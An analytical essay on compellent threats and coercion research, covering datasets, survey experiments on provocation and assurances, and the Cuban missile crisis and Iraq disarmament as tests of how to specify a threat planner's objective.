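The dataset excludes wartime threats, which are less reassuring. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser reviews a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who argues that American threats lost their effect as war became less of a burden on the United States, because threatening a war that would be little burden shows little resolve. As evidence, she reports that American compellent threats succeeded in six of eleven cases during the Cold War and two of eight afterwards. Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes.

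According to Chamberlain, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles obtained an armistice in Korea in 1953 by secretly threatening China with nuclear weapons. Sechser replies that there is no evidence that the threat reached Chinese officials, and that China made no concession it had not already agreed to.

In the second case, the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean in 1970 after Syrian tanks entered Jordan. Chamberlain credits the ships with ending the invasion. Sechser says that the Nixon administration sent them to deter Soviet interference, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.

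The third case is the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, after which North Vietnam signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost identical terms three months before, and it conquered South Vietnam about two years later. The United States also had to carry out its threat before North Vietnam signed.

Counting all three as failures cuts the Cold War rate from 55% to 27% and nearly erases the difference between the two periods. But the 27%, which is three successes out of eleven, depends on keeping all three cases in the sample. If the ships in 1970 were there for deterrence, that case is not one of compellence, and dropping it makes the rate three out of ten. If Dulles's threat never arrived, that case should be dropped too, which leaves three out of nine. Sechser claims only that the three cases are too ambiguous to support the idea of a golden age of American threats, not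 that they were clear failures. With nineteen cases in total, even the original difference was not statistically significant.

In two of these cases, Korea and the peace agreement with North Vietnam, the target had already agreed to much of what the challenger wanted. A before-and-after comparison therefore works only if it starts from what the target had already offered. Compellence is still easier to measure than deterrence, but by less than Sechser's 2011 article suggests, at least once a war is under way and the two sides are bargaining over terms.

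### Data that record something else

Many researchers have tested theories about threats on data collected for other purposes. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, examine the claim that democracies make more effective threats because their institutions let leaders show resolve credibly. They find that the datasets most often used to test this claim contain few successful threats by democracies, and that the outcome variables do not properly measure whether threats worked.

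The two most widely used datasets are Militarized Interstate Disputes and International Crisis Behavior. Sechser compared both with his own set of episodes, using generous rules for a match, and found counterparts for 124 of the 1,881 disputes from 1918 to 2001 and 117 of the 435 crises. The first dataset includes airspace violations and exchanges of fire between border guards. The second includes American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. None of these involved a clear coercive demand that a target could have complied with. Both datasets can also miss the most successful compellent threats, in which the target gives in at once and no crisis develops.

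A variable that accurately records how a dispute ended may still be the wrong measure of whether a threat worked, because a government can win by surprise attack without having threatened anyone. A planner trained on such outcomes would learn how to win disputes, though its designers might believe they had taught it to coerce. In the data on compellent threats, where every case includes a demand, democracies obtained full compliance 40.0% of the time and other governments 42.1%.

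Even the right outcome variable can mislead someone who uses it as a guide to action. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded in 36.2% of episodes, while those that spent less succeeded in 59.6%. Nuclear powers facing non-nuclear targets succeeded in 18.2%, compared with 45.8% for all other challengers. Threats accompanied by a show of force worked half the time, and threats without one worked 12.5% of the time. A government that took these figures as advice would cut its military spending and then make a show of force.

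Some scholars cited in Sechser's review think that powerful states' threats fail because they ask for too much, such as regime change or a valuable piece of the target's territory. Sechser himself argues that targets resist strong challengers to discourage further demands. The codebook records what kind of issue was at stake but not how much the challenger wanted, so a planner could not learn from it that smaller demands are easier to meet.

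The result on shows of force may also be due more to who makes them than to the shows themselves, since a government that mobilises troops is probably more serious to begin with. A Stanford dissertation, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent military mobilisation and verbal threat by an American president since 1970. Its results cast doubt on several standard theories of why such signals work, including those about reputation and assurances.

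### Deadlines and ultimata

Schelling held that a demand needs a deadline, and a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath calls compellence without one "pointless". Sechser did not require a deadline for a threat to be included in his dataset, and he reports that explicit deadlines are rare. Many of the 87 full successes must therefore have come without one. He thinks researchers should test whether a firm deadline improves the odds of success rather than make it part of the definition.

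Schelling's claim holds in a weaker form. Challengers sometimes imply a deadline without stating it, and a target can infer something about how long it has from troops massing on a border. Of the 87 successes, 81 came with some show of force.

In the 87 ultimata that Sweijs compiled, the challengers set a deadline. (Sechser's count of 87 successes is unrelated.) Sweijs sorts the ultimata into dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs and brinkmanship. They include Japan's ultimata to China in the 1930s and a Saudi-led coalition's demands on Qatar in 2017. Targets complied in almost half of the cases, and HCSS reports that challengers also got what they had demanded in most of the cases that escalated.

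In a 2017 interview with the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which HCSS republished, Sweijs described an earlier version of the data, with 86 cases up to 2015. Half of the targets did not give in. The challengers then turned to force or other coercive measures, and in the end they got their way in nine cases out of ten. The Netherlands was an exception. It issued several ultimatums to the Indonesian independence movement and followed them with military escalation, but still lost its colony under international pressure.

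Ultimata thus succeed about 50% of the time if the target has to comply in response to the threat alone, and about 90% of the time if the challenger only has to get what it demanded. Some of the targets counted only in the higher figure will have given in under attack, which is still coercion, while others may simply have been defeated. A planner scored by the second measure would have little reason to prefer a threat that works to one that fails and leads to a successful war.

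The compliance rate for ultimata is a little higher than Sechser's 41.4%, but the difference is a poor measure of what a deadline adds. Mark Fey, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, uses a formal model to show that for any equilibrium outcome of a complicated negotiation, some take-it-or-leave-it offer carries the same risk of war and the same division of benefits. If governments bargain as well as they can, those that issue ultimata should on average do as well as those that negotiate in other ways. An analysis of real crises fits that prediction. The result assumes that the challenger picks its offer well, so it does not hold for a planner that picks a bad one.

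The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* analyses more than 100 American attempts at coercion between 1991 and 2018, and finds that non-specific demands lowered the chance of success. One explanation it offers is that a target may misread an unclear demand and defy it by accident. This is the most direct evidence in these datasets that a poorly specified demand is also harder to achieve. But a demand may be vague because the challenger is divided or unsure, as Washington was in 1965 by Ellsberg's account. In that case, stating the demand more precisely would prevent the misunderstanding without making the target more willing to comply.

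## Experiments on provocation, assurances and loss of face

Datasets of past threats show how often targets refuse, but rarely why. Experimenters can get closer to the reasons by giving two randomly assigned groups the same crisis with one detail changed. Researchers have used this method to test two of the reasons for refusal that Sechser lists, the fear of further demands and the humiliation of yielding in public. They have also tested whether pressure itself can make people more determined to resist.

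### Pressure that raises resolve

Theories of coercion usually assume that a target becomes more willing to yield as resistance becomes more painful. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor seems instead to have made Americans more determined to fight. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call such an increase in resolve "provocation". It is hard to demonstrate from historical cases. A worsening quarrel may cause both the attack and the anger, or the public may have been willing to fight all along but had no occasion to say so. An attack may also reveal that the attacker has larger ambitions, which would give the target good reason to resist.

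In February 2016 Dafoe and colleagues recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All read that China wanted to restrict American military operations in the East China Sea. Some then read one of four versions of a recent incident, and the rest read about no incident.

Among respondents told of no incident, 40% were willing to use force to back the American claim, compared with 64% of those told that a Chinese plane had shot down an American one and killed the pilot. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some further military deaths from 27% to 38%. These effects were about six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people that American forces in the area were stronger than China's rather than weaker. Few respondents became reckless, however, and the share who would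 accept any risk of war, however high, rose only from 3% to 6%.

The shooting also made respondents think that China had more aggressive plans, so it may have changed their minds by giving them new information about China. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two versions in which a Chinese plane makes several dangerous passes at an American plane. In one it narrowly misses, and in the other it hits the American plane on the third pass and the American pilot dies. Respondents judged China's plans and strength about the same in both, but 58% supported force after the collision and 46% after the near miss. They also tolerated more deaths and a higher risk of war after the collision, but these differences could be due to chance. When the pilot died in a storm instead, resolve did not change, so people seem to react to harm that an adversary inflicts rather than to losses in general.

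None of the versions includes a verbal threat. The near miss is the closest to pressure without harm, and its 46% is six points above the group with no incident. With about 350 people in each group, chance could produce that gap. The evidence on verbal threats is historical. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public responded with the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute".

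Dafoe and colleagues explain provocation by honour and reputation, but their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that provocation exists. After either the shooting or the collision, respondents cared much more about punishing China and less about avoiding a deadly conflict. Their belief that America's reputation was at stake showed a borderline increase after the shooting and no clear increase after the collision. This matters because a challenger can protect a target's reputation by making its demands in private, but privacy does nothing to satisfy people who want revenge for a death. An apology might satisfy them. Dafoe and colleagues note that public apologies eased several real incidents, including a 2001 collision near Hainan Island that killed a Chinese pilot, so a planner's list of options should probably include apologising.

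A simple model shows how provocation could mislead a planner. Let C be the harm a target expects if it resists, V the value of what it would give up, and H the loss of honour and reputation from giving way. The target yields if C is greater than V + H. Suppose that C is 55, V is 50 and H is 10, so the target resists by a margin of 5. An air strike raises C to 75. A planner that treats H as fixed compares 75 with 60 and predicts surrender. But if the strike also raises H to 35, the target compares 75 with 85 and resists by a margin of 10.

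In the 40-launcher example, the any-date rule ranked a strike just above extending the deadline. If provocation cut the strike's chance of success from 50% to 47%, extending would rank first. If the chance stayed at 50% but an angry neighbour responded to a failed strike by bringing back the 30 launchers it had withdrawn, the strike's score under the proportional rule would fall from 67.5 to 30.

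Pressure can increase a target's resolve, and the planner should account for this in its predictions, not in its objective. Provocation therefore makes compellence harder to achieve and its results harder to predict, but the objective can stay the same.

### Power and the promise to stop

A target also has to consider what will happen if it complies. Let r be the chance that the challenger punishes it for refusing, and s the chance that the challenger punishes it or makes more demands even if it complies. Complying reduces the danger by r − s, so a larger difference gives the target more reason to yield.

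Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a challenger's power raises both chances, because a stronger state can punish defiance more easily but can also demand more later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra power raises r from 50% to 70% and s from 30% to 40%. The difference grows from 20 points to 30, and the threat works better. If r was already 95%, power might raise it only to 98% while raising s from 40% to 60%. The difference would then shrink from 55 points to 38, so the theory doesn't predict whether more power will help. Cebul and colleagues think a strong challenger can compensate by earning a reputation for restraint, through leaving alone those who complied in the past.

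They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents played policy advisers in a scenario set in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refused, China would harass American forces in the region. The researchers varied which country had the stronger forces there, and whether China had kept to a fictional 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

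The table gives the average change in respondents' answers. Respondents rated their belief in the threat and in the promise on five-point scales, and their willingness to resist on a four-point scale.

| What respondents read about China | Belief in its threat | Belief in its promise to stop | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the stronger forces | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| It kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

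Power strengthened the threat and weakened the assurance, as the theory predicts. Keeping the deal made the assurance more believable without making the threat less believable. Cebul and colleagues estimate that it also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, though it accounted for under 2% of the variation in their answers.

Cebul and colleagues developed the theory partly to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker states despite having the world's strongest forces. In their experiment, extra power helped the challenger on balance. They point out that the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat more believable. The theory's prediction that more power backfires when the threat is already certain remains untested.

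The result supports limiting a planner's later demands and suggests how broad the limit has to be. Respondents judged China by its treatment of Vietnam, so restraint towards one country helps in a dispute with another. A planner that scores each crisis separately would give that restraint no value and would press Vietnam for more. The later demand in the survey concerned American forces in the region, not the islands, so a clause that ruled out only further claims to islands would not have addressed the fear of that demand.

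### The assurance dilemma

A challenger can't change its size much during a crisis, but it can choose how to threaten. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that the steps a challenger takes to make its threat believable also make its promise to stop less believable. He calls this the "assurance dilemma".

Pauly's 2024 article examines the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, and *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) adds South Africa, Iraq and Libya. He used government archives, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, memoirs and interviews with officials, rather than surveys, to trace what leaders on both sides believed at each stage and whether the target gave way when threats became more believable or when assurances did.

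South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret while other governments pressed it to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. According to Pauly, its leaders concluded that conceding on the nuclear issue would bring no relief from sanctions, because the demand to end apartheid would remain. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid.

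Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003, and a common explanation is that the American invasion of Iraq that year frightened its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Pauly finds that Qaddafi responded to the invasion, and to Saddam Hussein's capture, by asking for assurances, because he suspected that the Americans and British meant to disarm him and attack anyway. They showed him intelligence about his programme so that he would know that confessing would not give them new grounds for threats. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

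Pauly has better evidence about what leaders thought than a survey does, but he has only four cases, all about nuclear programmes, and has to judge which belief was decisive in each. The Libyan case relies heavily on accounts from American and British participants, who may be inclined to credit their own diplomacy. Unlike Sechser, he also counts partial concessions as successes, so the two could classify the same crisis differently.

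Pauly gives three main reasons why a target may expect punishment after complying, each with a remedy that would need its own term in an objective:

- The challenger may have several demands and one punishment for all of them. The remedy is to attach each punishment to a single demand. If a planner's sanctions cover both launchers and political prisoners, its stop rule has to specify which sanctions end when the launchers go.
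- Another state may punish the target anyway. The temporal-logic clause that ends punishment after compliance binds only the challenger, so the author would have to add a condition about allies, or about a legislature that controls the sanctions.
- A concession may reveal something the challenger did not know and can use for a new threat. The remedy is to show the target what the challenger already knows, as in Libya. A planner will never recommend this if its objective puts a price on disclosing intelligence and no value on being believed.

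These terms add to what whoever writes the objective must specify, and they apply mostly to compellence. Pauly chose compellent cases because he considers assurance harder to convey there than in deterrence, but without deterrent cases he can't measure how much harder. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, a policy brief, he classes North Korea's denuclearisation as a compellent goal and warns that compellence can undermine deterrence. A planner with both goals towards the same country would need a rule for trading one against the other.

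### Demands that others can see

Johnson (1971), in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, studied humiliation in the laboratory. Twenty male students in Buffalo, New York, each played a board game against an accomplice of the experimenter. Players moved towards one of three goals, worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points, and were paid according to their points. After a student set off for the most valuable goal, the accomplice sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. The fine would cancel the prize, so a student who believed the threat would do better to go for the 1,000 points.

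A man plotted every move on a large wall map for half the students, and an attractive woman did so for the other half. Johnson expected young men to care more about looking weak in front of the woman. With the man watching, nine of ten students complied at once and the tenth complied later. With the woman watching, two complied at once, four complied after first defying the threat, and four never complied. The success rate in front of the woman was 20% for a challenger who required obedience at the next move, and 60% for one who would wait.

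The difference is large, but the experiment was very small, and an attractive observer may affect young men in ways other than threatening their pride. The students' answers to a questionnaire fit Johnson's explanation fairly well. Those the woman watched were less likely to think that greed motivated their opponent, and they cared less about avoiding the fine. Johnson suggests that they took the threat as a personal attack. He also describes an earlier experiment by Brown, in which people were more likely to retaliate against someone who had exploited them if an audience told them they looked foolish, even when retaliating left them worse off.

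Johnson concludes that threats work better in private. He didn't test this directly, because every student received the threat in a note and only who watched the moves varied. The woman could still see the student turn back, even though the threat was private. Secrecy can also protect a challenger that gives something in return, as it did with the American missiles in Turkey in 1962.

A government that can't hide a concession may still be able to explain it. For *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Quek and Johnston surveyed people in China in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan to find out how Chinese leaders could make concessions acceptable at home. Their results suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation, or pointing to the economic costs of war. American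 military threats could make the public more hostile and keep the leaders from backing down.

Some of these explanations require the challenger's cooperation. For example, a mediator is useful only if both sides accept one. A target that withdraws its forces and announces sanctions on the same day has arguably complied, but a planner that treated any hostile act as defiance would keep up the pressure. The partial-compliance rule has to allow such gestures because they make compliance bearable for the target.

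A designer might also deduct points for humiliating the target in public, but this could easily count the same harm twice. Suppose success is worth 100 points and, allowing for the target's embarrassment, a public ultimatum has a 60% chance of working and a private one 50%. The public ultimatum scores higher, 60 to 50. A 15-point deduction for publicity would lower its score to 45, below the private one, even though the 60% already accounts for embarrassment. The deduction makes sense only if humiliation causes harm that the score otherwise omits, such as revenge in a later crisis.

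### Citizens and governments

The survey respondents risked nothing by choosing to stand firm, whereas a government has to live with the result. A government also has intelligence reports, private channels and time to reconsider. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that political elites are more patient than the public and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. They infer that assurances should matter at least as much to leaders, and they found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policy makers. The research on elites is also a reason to doubt that leaders are as easily provoked as the respondents. Leaders may still have to answer to a provoked public, but a survey can't show how often they would give in to it.

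The two American surveys also made the United States the target of Chinese pressure, whereas most targets in Sechser's data are minor powers. Americans' responses to an imagined dispute with China may not predict how a small country's government would respond to a much larger country. Dafoe and colleagues obtained similar results in pilot studies, including one in China, but China is also a large country.

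### "Don't" and "you must"

None of these surveys compares compellent threats with deterrent ones. Dafoe and colleagues varied the harm, and Cebul and colleagues varied the challenger, but everyone in a given survey considered the same dispute. The surveys can show that provocation and distrust make targets resist, but not that they hinder compellence more than deterrence.

Direct comparisons of deterrent and compellent threats are hard to find. Johnson mentions one in passing, a preliminary study that was unpublished when he wrote. "Don't do it" threats produced the most compliance, close to 100% if they came early, and "you must do that" threats produced the least. But the "don't" threats ruled out only a few of the opponent's options, while an order to do one thing rules out all the others, so people may simply have resisted losing more of their freedom.

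Johnson's own experiment shows how hard it is to label a threat deterrent or compellent. He calls his threat deterrent because students were told not to go to a goal. But they had already set off towards it, so by Schelling's definition the threat was compellent.

A cleaner test would start a player at a fork with only two roads. "Don't take the left road" and "take the right road" would then require the same thing, so any difference in compliance would come from the wording. The experimenter could also give the same order to players who had already started down the left road, to measure the effect of having to turn back. A planner that uses temporal logic would treat the two orders at the fork as one goal, so it could account for a difference in people's reactions only in its model of the target.

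## Cuba, Iraq and Iran as tests of the terms

Officials who make threats rarely have to write down the whole objective first. They can start with a rough demand and settle the details when somebody asks or when the target complies in an unexpected way. Three crises in which the United States led the pressure show which details came up and how late: the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, Iraq's occupation of Kuwait and then its weapons programmes, and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and 2026.

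### The warnings of September 1962

The Cuban crisis began with a prohibition, which President Kennedy announced while the Soviet Union was shipping arms to Cuba in the summer of 1962. His *Statement on Cuba* of 4 September confirmed that Cuba had Soviet-made torpedo boats with 15-mile missiles, and that about 3,500 Soviet technicians were there or on their way. It reported no evidence of an organised combat force from the Soviet bloc, a Soviet base, "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" or "other significant offensive capability". Kennedy warned that if this changed, "the gravest issues would arise".

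Kennedy's warning leaves a good deal open as a deterrent objective. A ground-to-ground missile is easy to recognise, but a bomber can attack a city or defend a coast, and Kennedy did not say how much capability was "significant". He also did not specify a punishment, warning only of "the gravest issues". The Soviet government replied a week later that its arms in Cuba were purely defensive. Kennedy mostly judged weapons by what they could do, while Moscow judged them by their stated purpose, so it could count a nuclear missile meant to discourage an American invasion as defensive.

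Private assurances added another term, "long-range". In *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, Robert Kennedy (1962) recalled that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had told him in September that there were no "long-range missiles" in Cuba. Most of the missiles the Soviets sent were medium-range, but they could still reach Washington.

The warning also came late. Khrushchev had approved the deployment months earlier, and the first missiles reached Cuba within days of the warning. Kennedy thought he was telling the Soviets not to start a deployment, but they could comply only by reversing one already under way. A planner, working from outdated information, would have classed the goal as deterrence and left out the deadline and other terms that a demand for reversal needs.

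### A quarantine and a one-day deadline

Kennedy announced on 22 October that the Americans had found missile sites. He imposed a naval quarantine and called for the "prompt" dismantling and withdrawal of all offensive weapons, under United Nations observers, before the quarantine could end. His demands now included a success condition, a way to check it and a stop rule, but "prompt" was the only time limit. The next day's proclamation listed the cargo the navy would stop, including surface-to-surface missiles and bombers.

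Schelling points out that the blockade could not by itself remove the missiles. A planner would therefore have needed separate objectives for the ships and the missiles. By 25 October Soviet vessels were turning back, and an intelligence note in the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* was headed "Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay". A planner told to keep offensive weapons from entering Cuba would have reported success that day. Two days later, Kennedy complained in his *White House Statement* (1962) that work on the weapons already in Cuba was proceeding rapidly.

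A more definite deadline came on the evening of 27 October, after the loss of an American U-2 spy plane and its pilot over Cuba. Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) records that he told the ambassador Washington needed a commitment by the next day to remove the bases. He said this was "not an ultimatum", but he also said that the Americans would remove the bases if the Soviets did not, which made it an ultimatum by George and Simons's definition.

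The one-day limit applied to the promise to remove the missiles. Nobody could have shipped them home by Sunday, but Khrushchev could announce that he would, and he did so on 28 October. Robert Kennedy had said only "right away" about the removal. An objective for this crisis would therefore have needed a short time limit for the commitment and a longer one for carrying it out. A planner given only the short limit would have stopped monitoring Soviet compliance on 28 October, while one that applied that limit to the removal would have recommended an air strike against a government that had just given in.

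### Six dates for one success

Khrushchev promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive". He had accepted the American definition without specifying what it covered, and the two governments argued about it for the next three weeks. The Americans said it covered 42 Il-28 bombers, which were on the quarantine list. Soviet negotiators replied that the crisis had been about missiles and that the bombers were obsolete. Fidel Castro, whom nobody had consulted, regarded the aircraft as Cuba's.

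Castro also refused to let UN inspectors in. The Soviets instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships, and American ships and aircraft counted them. On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the bombers within 30 days. Kennedy ended the quarantine the same day, while noting that Cuba had still not allowed the UN to verify the removal. Depending on how the author had worded the success condition, a planner could have recorded success on any of these dates:

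| Date | What had happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1962 | Soviet ships were turning back | The missiles were in Cuba |
| 28 October | Khrushchev promised to remove the weapons | Nothing had left |
| About 9 November | The last medium-range missiles had sailed | The bombers were in Cuba |
| 20 November | Khrushchev promised to remove the bombers, and Kennedy ended the quarantine | The bombers had not left |
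| Early December | The bombers sailed | American missiles were still in Turkey |
| Late April 1963 | The last American missiles left Turkey | No UN inspector had searched Cuba |

A planner that applied Kennedy's speech of 22 October literally would never have ended the quarantine, because the UN observers the speech called for never came. One that counted only missiles would have ended it around 9 November, giving up the pressure Washington was still using to get the bombers out. The best record would probably have had two entries: the promise of 28 October, which was a good reason to put off an air strike, and the departure of the bombers in early December, when the weapons on the American list were first visibly gone.

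Even the December entry would have gone beyond what the Americans could observe. Until the start of that month, Cuba also held roughly 100 warheads for short-range nuclear weapons, which American intelligence had not found. A Soviet brigade also stayed behind, and Washington in effect dropped one of its conditions without anyone deciding to. On 4 September Kennedy had included an organised combat force among the things that would raise the gravest issues, but the brigade received little attention until 1979, when the Carter administration announced its presence as if it were new.

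### The missiles in Turkey

Khrushchev had also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to his memorandum, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that "no deal of this kind could be made". He added that if four or five months went by, he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily. Someone later crossed that sentence out by hand.

The Soviet account is plainer. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the Turkish bases, provided nobody connected it with Cuba. Dobrynin added that when Khrushchev put the understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned the letter and asked to keep the matter oral. The historian Barton Bernstein, working from partly declassified American papers, called the understanding a "hedged promise" in *Cuban Missile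 Crisis*.

The settlement included a concession by the challenger, with its own rough deadline, that could not appear in any public statement of terms. A planner that deducted points for every concession would have ranked this settlement below one without the Jupiters, even if the Soviet Union was much less likely to accept the second. It would have favoured this settlement if it deducted points only for public concessions. The distinction mattered a great deal to Kennedy's advisers, because NATO allies might have concluded that Washington would trade away their defences under pressure.

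The secrecy also distorted the record. In 1966 Schelling could mention only a widespread suspicion that the missiles in Turkey were part of a bargain. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, admitted removing an explicit reference to the trade. For more than twenty years, anyone who learned about coercion from the published history, as a language model does, would have read that a firm threat worked with little more offered in return than a promise not to invade Cuba.

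### Kuwait by 15 January

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw all its forces to the positions they had held on 1 August, and in November it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply. This demand is about as close as diplomacy gets to F≤T y, because it had a baseline, a deadline and a result that satellites could photograph.

The ultimatum to Iraq was still not fully specified. Resolution 678, which set the date, also required Iraq to carry out every relevant resolution passed since the invasion. These covered the release of foreigners, the annexation of Kuwait and Iraq's liability for damage. Iraq met one condition in December by letting the foreigners go, but kept its army in Kuwait. If Iraq missed the deadline, the resolution authorised "all necessary means" both to free Kuwait and to restore peace and security "in the area". Nobody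 defined when peace and security would count as restored. In 2003 the American and British governments cited the same resolution as part of their legal case for invading Iraq.

Iraq let the deadline pass, and air strikes began on 17 January. On 15 February Iraq said it was ready to withdraw, but attached conditions, including an Israeli withdrawal from occupied Arab land. A week later it accepted a Soviet plan to leave within 21 days of a ceasefire, but President Bush wanted the withdrawal to begin by noon on 23 February and finish within a week. The ground war started on 24 February.

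By then both sides accepted that Iraqi troops would leave Kuwait, and their timetables differed by two weeks. A rule that counted only how many troops had left, and not how fast, would have scored the two timetables almost the same. But a one-week withdrawal would probably have forced Iraq to abandon much of its heavy equipment, while three weeks would have let it take more home. If the United States also wanted to weaken the Iraqi army, its original demand did not include that aim, and a planner given only that demand would have had little reason to prefer a ground war to the Soviet plan.

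The clear demand did not persuade Saddam Hussein that obeying would help him. Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, quotes him telling a Soviet visitor in October that withdrawal would not end the "American siege of Iraq". The day before the deadline, he told Yemeni officials, "We have no guarantees if we withdraw". He may have been bargaining, since he was speaking to foreigners who might carry a better offer back to Washington. Either way, the case shows that threats alone can fail to compel even when the demand, here withdrawal, is easy to specify and check.

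### Proving an absence

After the war, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 banned Iraq from having nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held, and had to destroy it or give it up under international supervision.

Anyone could see whether Iraq had complied with the demand to leave Kuwait. Compliance with the demand to disarm was harder to verify, because once the weapons Iraq had declared were gone, nobody could tell whether it had none left or was hiding others well. Deterrence usually has this problem of verifying an absence, but in Iraq compellence had it too.

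Iraq made its disarmament much harder to prove. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* reports that the regime secretly destroyed its remaining banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and shut down the programmes soon afterwards. According to Pauly, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil argued that Iraq should admit only what the UN already knew, and told the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure to leave out everything else. The reasoning was that once the rest was gone, the false declaration would become true. But Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses and had got rid of much of the evidence that could have proved they were gone.

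Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains why the regime could not easily correct this. Sanctions stayed if it went on denying, but new revelations also made them less likely to end, because they proved that the regime had lied. An extract from the historian Gudrun Harrer in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) gives a small example. If Iraq had admitted to a forgotten filament-winding machine, which could be used to make centrifuges, inspectors would have asked what else it had failed to declare.

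Honesty could count against Iraq, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an inspector starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that each round of searches has a 60% chance of finding them if they exist. After three rounds that find nothing, the chance that weapons remain falls to 6%. If each round has only a 10% chance of finding them, it falls only to 42%. Every time Iraq admitted to having fooled an earlier inspector, it gave the next one a reason to assume that searches were less likely to find weapons. Iraq disclosed far more about its past programmes after Kamil defected in 1995, which made it more transparent but also less believable.

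The terms also need a threshold, because the chance never reaches zero however many searches come up empty, and somebody has to decide whether 6% is low enough. The Security Council never set a threshold, and its members would have been unlikely to agree on one.

Orders inside Iraq did not always produce disclosures either. Saddam told officials in August 1995 to cooperate fully, but they kept behaving as if they had something to hide. Braut-Hegghammer attributes part of this to principal-agent problems, in which subordinates have different information and incentives from their leader. An official who handed over a hidden document might anger Saddam even if Saddam had asked for it. Pauly thinks this explanation puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the Americans and their allies could have made disclosure safer but did not see that they needed to. The two accounts are fairly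 compatible. The objective would have needed a rule that counts admitting an old violation as progress, because otherwise a planner would lower Iraq's score each time an official admitted one.

By 2002 Iraq's disarmament had largely become a matter of checking records. Resolution 1441 gave Iraq 30 days to produce a full declaration, and Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported in January 2003 that Iraq had once declared 8,500 litres of anthrax and said it had destroyed them in 1991, but had offered no convincing evidence of the destruction. A gap in the accounts could mean a hidden stockpile or lost records. In February Blix told the Security Council about some 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent and warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

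In the same weeks, Blix ordered Iraq to start destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles on 1 March because they had flown further than the 150-kilometre limit in tests. Iraq began that day, with inspectors watching, and had destroyed dozens by the time the war started. The government, the inspectors and the threat were the same as for the anthrax, but this time Iraq had the weapons and could destroy them, and the demand rested on a numerical limit.

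### When sanctions would end

Resolution 687 contained two stop rules. The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the weapons terms. The ban on most imports depended on a regular review of Iraq's "policies and practices", a phrase that could mean almost anything. American officials then added a condition that was in neither rule. In May 1991 President Bush said he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam remained in power, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

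In a recording from August 1991 that Pauly quotes, Saddam complains that he has given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread". He was exaggerating what he had disclosed, but he had a point about the lack of reward. Pauly rates the credibility of the promise to lift sanctions as medium in 1995, when Iraq made large disclosures, and low from 1996 to 1998, when it made none and finally stopped cooperating. Threats remained highly credible throughout. This is fairly strong evidence that the lack of a credible assurance mattered, although Kamil's defection also forced Iraq to disclose more in 1995, and Pauly assigned the ratings himself.

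The pressure also had no limit based on harm to bystanders. *The Gulf War's Afterlife (2021)* describes how successive American governments tried to contain Saddam while relieving a humanitarian crisis that the war had helped create among Iraqis. The UN later let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, which changed the pressure but did not settle what would end it.

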